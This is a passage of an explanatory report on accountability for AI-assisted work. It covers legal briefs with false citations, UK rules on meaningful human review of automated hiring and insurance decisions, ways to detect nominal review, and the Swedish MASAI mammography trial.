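1. When several people share a check, each makes less effort.
2. When the check fails, it is hard to tell which of them was at fault.
3. Sharing a check therefore weakens accountability.

The claim about effort does little to support the conclusion, because effort affects how many errors get through but not whether anyone has to answer for them. Three people who each make half an effort may catch fewer errors than one careful person would, but all three could still have to answer for what they missed. A team could also check very well and keep no record of who did what. The argument rests instead on the claim that sharing hides who was at fault.

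In *Lacey*, it did not stay unclear for long who was responsible. Wilner demanded a sworn explanation of how the false material got into the brief and who was responsible, and he received one three days later. The three accounts broadly agreed. But he had powers that most people lack, and the lawyers had emails that recorded each handover. A client who received a bad report from two consultancies could not make their staff give evidence without suing.

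Outsiders know much less about what happened at Deloitte. Most of the Deloitte names were removed from the released correspondence, and neither those letters nor the chief executive's apology explains who should have reviewed the report. Deloitte may well know. The apology mentions "appropriate actions" under the firm's internal policies, without giving details. Outsiders can see that Deloitte was at fault, but not whether a particular reviewer skipped a check or whether anyone was asked to do one.

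AI may make it harder to trace a fault even inside an organisation. In a commentary on Mondaq, lawyers who advise financial firms argue that knowledge of an AI system is usually divided among technology, operations, compliance and risk teams. They also think people feel less ownership of a remote, opaque system's decisions, and so are less likely to intervene when something seems wrong. This is plausible, but it is the lawyers' opinion. They cite a survey in which about 60% of financial services leaders worried that over-reliance on AI could hold back employees' critical thinking, but this measures the leaders' concerns rather than effects on their staff.

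#### Whether the firm's liability is enough

For compensation, it largely doesn't matter who was at fault, because the firm is liable whoever it was. State Farm did not have to show which of Lacey's lawyers should have opened the cases, or even which firm was more to blame. The Australian department got its money back without identifying a careless consultant.

English law may work similarly when the fault lies with an AI supplier. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes a recent legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which gives the example of a hospital trust using a defective AI diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, but it may be able to recover a contribution from the developer. The trust and the developer, rather than the patient, therefore have to work out who was at fault.

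Compensation is only part of accountability. Lacey's firms paid State Farm, but she lost her request for documents, which the payment could not restore. Professional regulators discipline individuals as well as firms, so they need to know whom to investigate. A penalty may also be too small to change a large firm's habits. Deloitte kept nearly four-fifths of its contract's original value, although the publicity probably harmed it more than the refund did.

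A liable firm has a reason to find out what went wrong, and it can interview its staff and read their emails. If it does this and changes how they work, its liability has made up for much of what outsiders cannot see. But the same mistake can happen again if the firm treats the penalty as a business expense. A client or regulator should therefore ask the firm for money and also, as Wilner did, for an account of how the error got through.

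It can also be reasonable not to punish the individuals. Wilner gave weight to the lawyers' candour, and people who expect a penalty may be less willing to admit mistakes. In *Cork*, the firm's misleading explanation made its position considerably worse. An individual can be accountable in an important sense by giving a full and public explanation, even if the firm pays. So shared checking weakens accountability mainly when nobody records who was supposed to check what, and nobody outside has the power to find out.

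### The Civil Justice Council and the named lawyer

An obvious remedy is to make one identifiable person responsible. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, considered this in its consultation *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), which closed on 14 April. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Update On Consultation Responses Regarding Use Of AI* (2026) explains that the council proposed no further rules on AI for lawyers' documents that name the responsible lawyer. The alternative was for that lawyer to declare whether anyone had used AI. Most respondents thought existing professional duties were enough. *Deploying artificial intelligence responsibly*, a consultation response held by Northumbria University, goes further and calls additional regulation of responsibility for legal documents unnecessary.

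The Civil Justice Council issued its final report, with 15 recommendations, on 29 October 2026. It rejected a general requirement to declare the use of AI in skeleton arguments and in statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claim or defence). But it wants the court rules to make clear that a specific legal professional must take responsibility for each document, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). The technology lawyers' society SCL adds that, in the council's view, lawyers who use AI do not pass any of that responsibility to its supplier.

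The council proposes stricter rules for evidence. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because courts want their evidence in their own words. Experts could use AI this way if they declared it and gave the other side enough information to test their methods. These are recommendations for the committee that writes the court rules, and Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) confirms that they are not yet in force.

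A declaration in the draft brief might have helped in *Lacey*, because the K&L Gates lawyers did not know that the outline came partly from AI. But declarations have practical problems. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) reports that the council avoided technical definitions of AI partly because companies are building it into so many products, and partly because definitions could lead to expensive side disputes. If nearly every lawyer used AI in some form, nearly every document would carry the declaration, and readers would soon ignore it. A declaration also doesn't show whether the citations are right.

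The lawyers in *Lacey* would have gained more from a note sent with the outline, stating where each citation came from and whether anyone had read the case. The note would have been useful even if a tired trainee, rather than AI, had made the mistakes, and it would have revealed nothing about the team's methods to the other side.

Naming a lawyer would have made only a limited difference. One lawyer had already signed the brief in *Lacey*, and under US federal rules a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The Ellis George partner had also told his colleagues that his firm would take responsibility for finalising and filing the brief. The K&L Gates partner took this to include checking the citations, so putting one person in charge gave the others a reason to be less careful.

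The allocation failed partly because "finalising" was vague and could mean either correcting the layout or reading 27 cases. If the partner had written that he would open every authority himself, or had asked the associate to do it, at least one of them would have known the job was his. The signed statements in *Elden* avoid this problem by specifying what each person checked. A name alone, such as that of RICS's named surveyor, does not specify this.

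Even a specific assurance that AI output has been checked can be wrong. Lewis Silkin describes *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case in which an expert said she had used AI as an administrative tool and had reviewed and verified all the content. Her report still contained the AI's comments on its own draft, including a remark that the new version was "about half the length". The court gave her evidence no significant weight, partly for this reason. She was clearly accountable for the report, but that had not ensured that anyone read it properly.

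English judges have adopted a stricter rule for their own work. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports a statement by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. Exhaustive review by one named person is probably workable here because a judge can choose how much AI material to use, whereas a firm that produces thousands of valuations overnight cannot have one person verify them all.

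### Senior managers and the FCA's examples

For high-volume systems, the named person is accountable for the checking arrangements. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms and holds certain senior managers responsible for particular areas of the business. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements.

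The FCA expects firms to answer for the outputs and outcomes of the AI systems they build, buy or use. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek information and expertise when they need it. It also wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a formality. The law firm that wrote the summary advises having a named senior manager responsible for each use of AI from the design stage, which is the firm's wording but fits the FCA's approach.

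Some of the failures the FCA found resemble those in *Lacey*. Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so when a risk appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate it or challenge a decision. Adding controls later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had accepted their suppliers' assurances without testing them, much as K&L Gates accepted its co-counsel's research. The summaries do not give the number of firms with these problems, so it is unclear how common they are.

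A standard of reasonable steps suits proportionate review quite well. A manager cannot read every output of a system that answers thousands of customers a day, but can be asked why the firm checks 60 answers a month rather than 600, who decides when errors are serious enough to stop the system, and what happened after the last bad sample.

Law firms in England already have something similar. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* explains that the solicitors' regulator expects a firm's compliance officer to be responsible for regulatory compliance when the firm introduces new technology. An individual lawyer remains responsible for each document. These duties need not overlap much. In *Cork*, the supervisors were responsible for looking up the rule. A compliance officer could have been asked whether anyone had tested if staff followed the firm's policy of checking every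 output.

### Elish's objection: blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, objects that a named person may take the blame for something they could not control. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator may similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the organisation or the technology.

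This objection hardly applies to the Ellis George partner. He chose the AI tools, knew where the citations came from and could have checked them or asked a colleague to. It applies much better to a clerk who has to approve more decisions than they can read, did not choose the system and gets no explanation of its outputs. If one of those decisions is wrong, the clerk's name is on it, while the manager who set the quota may be able to claim that a human reviewed every case.

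An organisation might reply that the clerk accepted the job and could have refused to approve anything they had not read. This is fair if refusing is a real option, but much less fair if refusing would make the clerk miss their target or lead a supervisor to pass the case to someone quicker. Naming the clerk could then weaken accountability, since people looking for someone to blame would stop before reaching the manager who designed the process.

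To answer Elish's objection, an organisation has to give the named person enough time to do the work. At 15 minutes per case, as in the earlier legal research example, reading the relevant parts of all 27 authorities in *Lacey* would take six hours and 45 minutes. A partner with a trial starting the same day was unlikely to have that much time. If the drafters had left a note showing that they had already read 18 of the cases, he would have needed two hours and 15 minutes for the other nine. In a more extreme example, from health insurance, approvals were given in seconds.

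The person also needs the authority to reject an output, ask for more time or stop the system, without having to persuade the people whose targets depend on it. A lawyer can ask for an extension or leave out a citation they have not verified. A bank might agree an error rate at which the manager can switch off its AI system, and let the manager go to the board if a colleague objects. The FCA's good examples include clearly defined triggers for escalation.

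The information they need depends on their job. Someone who signs a document needs to know where its contents came from and which parts a colleague has verified. When Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, he explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. Most people who review AI work won't know the subject that well, so they need the sources. A senior manager needs the results of random samples, the number of outputs each reviewer handles and notice of any change to the model. Without these, the manager may not know that a system they are responsible for has been failing for months.

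An organisation can test whether these conditions hold before anything goes wrong. It can compare how long each review takes with how long a proper one needs. It can also check how often reviewers reject outputs, although a low rate may only mean that the outputs are good. A more direct test is to add a few known errors to the queue and see whether reviewers notice them. The organisation should tell reviewers that it does this and, before the outputs are used, remove any planted errors they missed.

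Meeting these conditions costs money, and naming someone does not give an organisation more reviewing time. If the organisation decides to sample outputs instead of reading them all, the unread ones should carry the name of the manager who made that decision.

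## Decisions about people: hiring and health insurance

UK surveyors can check a random sample of their AI outputs, but a UK employer that uses AI to reject job applicants can't do the same and still claim that a person made each decision. Data protection law treats a decision as automated unless someone was meaningfully involved in making it, and the regulator applies this test to each applicant separately. Employers may let software decide, but they must then give applicants an explanation and a way to challenge the result. Many employers seem to provide neither a proper review nor these safeguards.

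### The UK test for an automated decision

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) has rules for decisions that software makes about people. Parliament rewrote them in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new version took full effect on 5 February 2026. The rules cover "significant" decisions, which have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. They apply if the decision is solely automated, meaning there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

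On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, issued draft guidance on the new rules. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), refusing someone a benefit or a visa has a legal effect. Automatically rejecting an online credit application, or recruiting without meaningful human involvement, has a similarly significant effect. A video service's recommendations usually don't have such an effect. When a decision seriously affects a few people but hardly affects others, an organisation that can't reliably tell them apart should protect all of them.

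Software can also apply a rule without making a decision of its own. If a shop's payment system rejects cards that the shop has chosen not to accept, a person made that decision in advance. Software makes a decision when it evaluates someone, for instance by predicting from their payment history whether they would be a reliable tenant. An employer could therefore probably have software remove applicants who lack a driving licence that the job requires, but the rules would apply if the software removed applicants because it predicted they would do the job badly.

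For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the person to:

- review the decision at a point when this can change the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

A person should review every decision before the organisation acts on it. Designing the system doesn't count as review, because that happens long before anyone applies, and neither does entering the data. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning. That decision has meaningful human involvement, even though the system prompted it.

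Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the legal test concerns what happened in each case. A recruiter who reads 60 of 600 rejections might learn a good deal about the tool's error rate, but the other 540 applicants were rejected without human involvement.

The Act does not mention spot checks, but it does require organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, in which software analyses personal data to evaluate someone. The ICO is concerned that reviewers may find a complex profile difficult to explain or challenge. Most of the other detail is the ICO's interpretation, and ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that settle whether particular kinds of case involve people meaningfully. The draft guidance sets no minimum time for a review, and two minutes on a short application might well be enough.

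The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to finish the guidance over the summer, and that a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will feed into that code. The ICO does not seem to have published the final version by 13 November, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The position on spot checks could therefore still change, although the requirement for more than a token review is much older than the draft.

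### The ICO's findings on recruitment

In March 2026 the ICO also published a report on automated recruitment. Its key finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many employers using automated tools are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The evidence came from more than 30 employers that had volunteered to talk to the ICO, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), so the report can't show how common the problems are nationally.

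Most of the employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* thought their tools only supported decisions. In a common arrangement, software scores candidates on their written applications and skills tests, and hiring managers see the scores on a dashboard and manually select candidates for the next stage. The employers regarded this as human involvement, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when applications piled up. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

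In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, and that these decisions are solely automated even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

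The table adds invented numbers to this case, for a job with 600 applicants.

| Colour | Applicants | What the manager does | Time | Solely automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 60 | Reads each one for 10 minutes | 10 hours | None |
| Amber | 140 | Reads 70 for five minutes each, rejects the rest unread | 5 hours 50 minutes | 70 |
| Red | 400 | Glances at each for three seconds and rejects it | 20 minutes | 400 |

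The manager spends about 2% of the time on two-thirds of the applicants. The ICO's conclusion is about the red candidates, but the same reasoning should apply to amber candidates whom the manager rejects unread. If it does, 470 of the 600 decisions, or 78%, are solely automated.

The manager is also checking the wrong candidates to catch the tool's most harmful mistakes. The manager will probably notice if someone is wrongly marked green, either while reading the answers or at the interview, but probably nobody will notice if a good candidate is wrongly marked red. If 5% of the red candidates deserved an interview, all 20 of them would lose their chance, and the employer would have no reason to suspect it.

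A red mark may be unreliable. *Humanless Resources?*, published by Privacy International in July 2026, reports tests of two AI recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than ones written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. Privacy International is a campaigning organisation and tested only two products. But if other tools are equally inconsistent, some candidates near the line between amber and red will be marked red by chance, and a manager who looks only at the colour cannot tell that this has happened.

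Employers could fairly object that managers skimmed CVs long before AI. A manager who glanced at 400 CVs for three seconds each, with no score attached, would fall outside these rules, and the applicants would be no better off. The rules address whether a person decides, but don't ensure that the person decides well. Still, one reason to worry more about AI tools is that a fault in a popular one can count against the same person at every employer that uses it. Hasty managers make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one manager overlooks may succeed elsewhere.

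#### Official figures probably undercount automated decisions

Surveys of automated decision-making rely on organisations to classify their own systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making. Among large businesses the figure was 10%. The ICO infers that true use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Its recruitment report casts doubt on that inference, because the employers it covers also believed their managers were involved.

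The impact assessment cites other research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These answers have the same weakness, because a manager who glances at 400 red candidates could honestly say they check the outputs. In a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely. The surveys cover different groups, and Zinc has an interest in the subject because it sells recruitment services, but the gap between 1% and 37% is too large to ignore.

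### Automating with safeguards

The ICO gives employers a choice. They can have someone properly consider every candidate, or they can let the software decide and give candidates the safeguards in the law. Until February 2026 UK law prohibited significant solely automated decisions except in specific circumstances. It now generally permits them, provided that the organisation:

- gives people information about the decision
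- lets them make representations, or put their own side of the case
- lets them obtain human intervention
- lets them contest the decision.

Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), people need to know what the system decided about them in particular, and why, so a general privacy notice does not satisfy the duty to give information. To challenge a refusal, a loan applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified.

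Human intervention means that a person reviews the decision afterwards, on request, and can change it. The reviewer should see all the data the system used and anything the applicant adds, and needs much the same training and authority as someone involved in the decision from the start. The organisation must respond within a month, or up to three months if the request is complex or the applicant makes several requests. Spot checks don't meet this requirement, because the applicant must be able to start the review.

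LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in UK public bodies, points out that human review has two legal roles. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law may also require an organisation to provide it. An organisation that automates every initial decision may therefore still need qualified reviewers.

The ICO found that few employers offered the full set of safeguards. *Transparency and safeguards* describes one employer whose privacy policy stated only that screening "may be automated". Another had an online form for challenging decisions but never directed candidates to the policy that linked to it. A third used a chatbot to interview candidates and emailed them an explanation of their right to human intervention, but had no process for handling requests. Some employers referred candidates to the tool provider's privacy information.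 The ICO objected that this made the provider look accountable for decisions that were the employer's responsibility.

An employer that wrongly believes its managers are reviewing every candidate has no reason to set up safeguards for automated decisions. Rejected candidates then get no real review before the decision and no effective way to ask for one afterwards. They would be better off with a clearly automated process that has a working appeal.

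### People who never ask for a review

Almost all the employers the ICO asked said that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Some candidates may have thought the decision was fair, but others may not have known that software had scored them, may have found another job, or may have worried about spoiling a later application. The low number of challenges is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were right.

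In the example above, the tool wrongly rejected 20 of the 400 red candidates. Suppose 2% of the 400, or eight people, ask for a review. If the wrongly rejected candidates are no more likely to ask than anyone else, the eight will include an average of 0.4 of them. People with a good case may be more likely to ask, but even if a quarter of the 20 do and the reviewer gets every case right, the other 15 will still have lost their chance.

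This kind of protection is particularly difficult to provide in hiring. Someone refused a loan may notice that the lender has the wrong income or an old address. A job candidate can spot factual errors too, but the outcome also depends on how they compare with people whose applications they will never see. The employer may also have filled the job before the one-month deadline for answering a request. The ICO advises organisations to consider how far they could reverse a decision's effects in time. For an employer, this might mean inviting challenges before interviews begin.

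Complaints can still help people who don't complain, if the employer learns from them. The ICO wants organisations to track the results of reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. If three of the eight reviews went in the candidate's favour because the tool had misread foreign qualifications, the employer could recheck every candidate with foreign qualifications.

Since complaints are a poor guide to the tool's error rate, an employer that automates should also read a random sample of the tool's rejections. This wouldn't replace any of the four safeguards, but it would provide evidence about the candidates who didn't complain. If the sample contained several good candidates, the employer could change the threshold and reconsider the other rejected candidates before hiring anyone.

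### The stricter European rule

The EU has kept the approach that the UK abandoned. Article 22 of its GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects to cases where the person explicitly consents, the law authorises the decision, or a contract makes it necessary (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). European regulators have interpreted this as a prohibition with exceptions, and since 2017 their guidelines have required human involvement to be more than a token review.

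The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Similar reasoning could apply to a recruitment score that managers nearly always follow. The rule might then cover the company that produced the score as well as the employer that used it.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has addressed recruitment more directly, in a warning to a company that was considering a tool to score and rank CVs. The company had described the tool as support and promised that a person would always make the final decision. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment And Publishes Guidance*, the AEPD responded that the person must be able to assess the score critically and reach a conclusion that the tool has not determined in advance.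 The AEPD issued the warning as a preventive measure and did not find that the company had broken the law.

Reaching an independent conclusion takes more than the power to override. A manager may have full authority to override a candidate's red rating and still never form their own view, because they see the colour before they read the candidate's answers, if they read them at all. Automation bias could cause this even when the manager has plenty of time.

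#### Uber's deactivated drivers

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about it. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation could become permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the incidents occurred between 2018 and 2022.

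Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company called the fine disproportionate and said that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report. The appeal may have to settle what Uber's staff did in those cases.

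Uber pointed out that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. This may be a good argument for a smaller fine, but it makes a lack of review harder to excuse, because one person spending an hour on each driver could have considered all 126 cases in less than four weeks. There may have been many more temporary suspensions, but where a decision is rare and takes away someone's income, exhaustive review requires little work compared with the harm.

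More cases may follow in recruitment. *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post by the software vendor Privacy Track, reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has chosen automated hiring decisions for its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

### Health insurance

Insurers may use AI to recommend whether to pay a claim for medical treatment. A refusal can leave someone with a large bill or without the treatment. The ICO lists the denial of insurance and access to medical care among the effects that can make a decision significant, so a refusal to pay for an operation would very probably count as significant.

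UK law is stricter on health insurance claims than on most hiring because claims contain health data, which is special category data. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation may not make a significant, solely automated decision based even partly on such data unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has given explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law.

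Nominal review can therefore have worse legal consequences for a health insurer than for a typical employer. An employer whose managers have been approving rejections without considering them can usually choose to automate openly and add the four safeguards. A health insurer in the same position may have been making decisions the law prohibits, and offering an appeal would not make them lawful. Unless it can meet one of the conditions, it has to give its reviewers enough time to consider each claim.

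In a hypothetical example, software recommends refusing 500 claims, and a doctor approves all 500 refusals in an hour. That allows 7.2 seconds for each, enough to read the patient's name and the recommendation but not the medical notes. The doctor has the right qualifications and the authority to disagree, but could not have considered the relevant data. To spend six minutes on each claim, the doctor would need 50 hours.

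The insurer could reduce the doctor's review time without making the review less careful. Some refusals may follow from a fixed rule, such as one against paying for treatment after a policy has expired, and software that only applies such a rule may not be making a decision of its own. If 400 of the 500 refusals were of this kind, the doctor would need ten hours to review the remaining 100. Someone would still have to check that the insurer had the right dates.

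Another sensible approach would be to pay straightforward claims automatically and have doctors review only the refusals, since a wrong refusal usually harms the patient much more than a wrong payment does. However, the UK rules also cover favourable decisions, so an automatic approval that relied on health data might need to meet the same conditions. Explicit consent is probably the most practical of these, as long as patients who refuse it can have their claims considered another way.

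California will soon regulate automated decisions in employment and healthcare services. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law must tell people before using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, according to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*. They must generally also let people opt out, and explain afterwards how the system used their information. Whether a particular insurance refusal comes under these rules depends on the law's definitions and exemptions.

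A business does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. This exception has the same weakness as review on request in the UK, although a patient facing a large bill has more reason to appeal than a candidate who can apply elsewhere. A business also does not have to offer an opt-out from a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess how well someone would do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. An applicant in California could therefore have no right to a human decision, while an applicant in the UK could ask for one after an automated decision.

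### How to detect nominal review

In 2019 the ICO advised that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The law may treat these reviewers' decisions as solely automated.

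To show genuine assessment, the organisation needs evidence of what the reviewer did, and each kind has its own weaknesses.

#### Time spent and files opened

The time a manager spends on a candidate can show that the review was inadequate, but it can't prove that the review was proper. If a candidate's answers take two minutes to read, a manager who rejects the candidate in three seconds has not read them. A manager who takes ten minutes may have read them closely or may have been doing something else. Averages can also mislead. The manager in the table spends an average of 97 seconds on each of the 600 candidates, which sounds reasonable, but separating the results by colour reveals the problem.

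A log of opened files is more specific. If the manager opened the answers of 58 green candidates and only four red ones, the employer has good evidence that most red candidates got no review. But managers who know that the employer counts clicks may open files without reading them. A one-sentence reason for each rejection is harder to fake, provided the employer occasionally compares the reasons with the applications.

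#### Reversal rates

Suppose the manager reviews 400 red candidates and reverses none of the tool's recommendations. If the tool is wrong about 5% of them, and a careful manager notices 70% of the errors, there should be about 14 reversals:

400 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 14

The chance of seeing no reversals would be less than one in a million. But if the tool is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, a careful manager would have about a 76% chance of reversing nothing. The reversal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a separate estimate of the tool's error rate.

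To get one, the employer can have a second recruiter read 100 randomly chosen rejected applications without seeing the colours. If the recruiter finds five good candidates, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, with a 95% range of about 1.6% to 11%. Even at 1.6%, a careful manager would have had only about a 1% chance of making no reversals in 400 cases. The employer could then be fairly confident that the manager's review was nominal, or at least that the two recruiters had very different ideas of a good candidate. It should discuss the five applications with both of them before deciding which explanation is right.

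Employers shouldn't set a target for reversals. A manager who has to reverse 3% of recommendations can do so by picking candidates at random.

#### Seeded errors

An employer can measure the detection rate more directly by planting errors. It might write 20 strong applications from fictional candidates, mark them red and mix them in with the real ones. If the manager rescues 14, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the 95% range is about 46% to 88%. If the manager rescues none, the result is much clearer, because a manager who noticed more than 14% of such errors would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 20.

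The planted applications have to be realistic, because a manager may catch an obvious mistake and still miss the subtle ones that the tool makes. Using fictional people avoids risking a real candidate's chances. In health insurance, a doctor would need to write the test claims, which makes the exercise more expensive, but a wrong refusal can do enough harm to justify the cost.

#### Hiding the score

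None of these tests shows whether reviewers reach an independent conclusion, as the Spanish regulator requires. An employer could test this by hiding the colour from managers for a random sample of applications. If managers reject 95% of red candidates when they can see the colour and 70% when they can't, the colour is changing the outcome for about a quarter of the red candidates.

This doesn't show that the managers are wrong to follow the tool's colour, since it may reflect something they missed. To find out, the employer would have to interview some of the candidates on whom the two groups disagreed. But it would be hard to argue that the colour merely supports the managers' decisions if so many of them depend on it.

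#### What happens to reviewers who disagree

In 2019 the ICO also wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the system without fear of being penalised. Otherwise, as Elish warns, they could be blamed for something they did not control. The employer can check whether managers who often disagree with the tool have heavier workloads or lower performance ratings than those who rarely do. If disagreeing makes a manager miss targets, more training is unlikely to help.

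The employer or insurer holds nearly all of this evidence. A rejected candidate can't see how long the manager spent on their application, and a driver can't see whether anyone opened their file. The ICO wants organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved in each decision. If the record includes the time spent, the files opened and the reasons given, a regulator can test the claim of human review years later. In the Uber case, some of the incidents were eight years old when the fine was announced.

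## Breast screening: directing readers by risk

Breast screening programmes learn about many of the cancers they miss, because the women develop symptoms and a registry records the diagnosis, whereas an employer rarely learns that it rejected a good candidate without reading the application. Swedish researchers used such registry records in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women to test whether radiologists could safely do less reading of mammograms (breast X-rays). Other researchers have measured how well radiologists read mammograms when an AI system gives them wrong advice.

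### Double reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which the second reading found only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading easily.

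The second reading isn't always independent of the first. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram separately and, if either finds it suspicious, discuss it with a head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In the Swedish region that ran the trial, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. That probably makes the second reading less useful, so Swedish double reading may have been easier for an AI-supported method to match.

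Radiologists "recall" a woman when they call her back for more tests. Recall in document searches has a different meaning and is equivalent to sensitivity in screening, which is the share of cancers that screening finds. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.

### The MASAI trial

The trial, called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The researchers excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

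In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the researchers told them to read the images before looking at the marks. The researchers also told them to call back women in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

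So every mammogram had at least one human reader, and the risk score determined only whether it had a second. This is exhaustive review, with the depth of checking proportionate to risk.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
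| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The 44% is based on the number of readings, including those at consensus meetings, not the time they took. If radiologists take longer when they know they are reading alone, the time saved is smaller.

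The researchers had also set a safety limit in advance, which required AI-supported reading to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. When they checked after about 80,000 women had joined, it was finding 6.1, so the trial continued.

MASAI tested several changes at once. The AI group had fewer second readings, and its radiologists also saw risk scores and marks on the images. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes. A screening programme that used the scores to reduce second readings but left out the marks might not get the same result.

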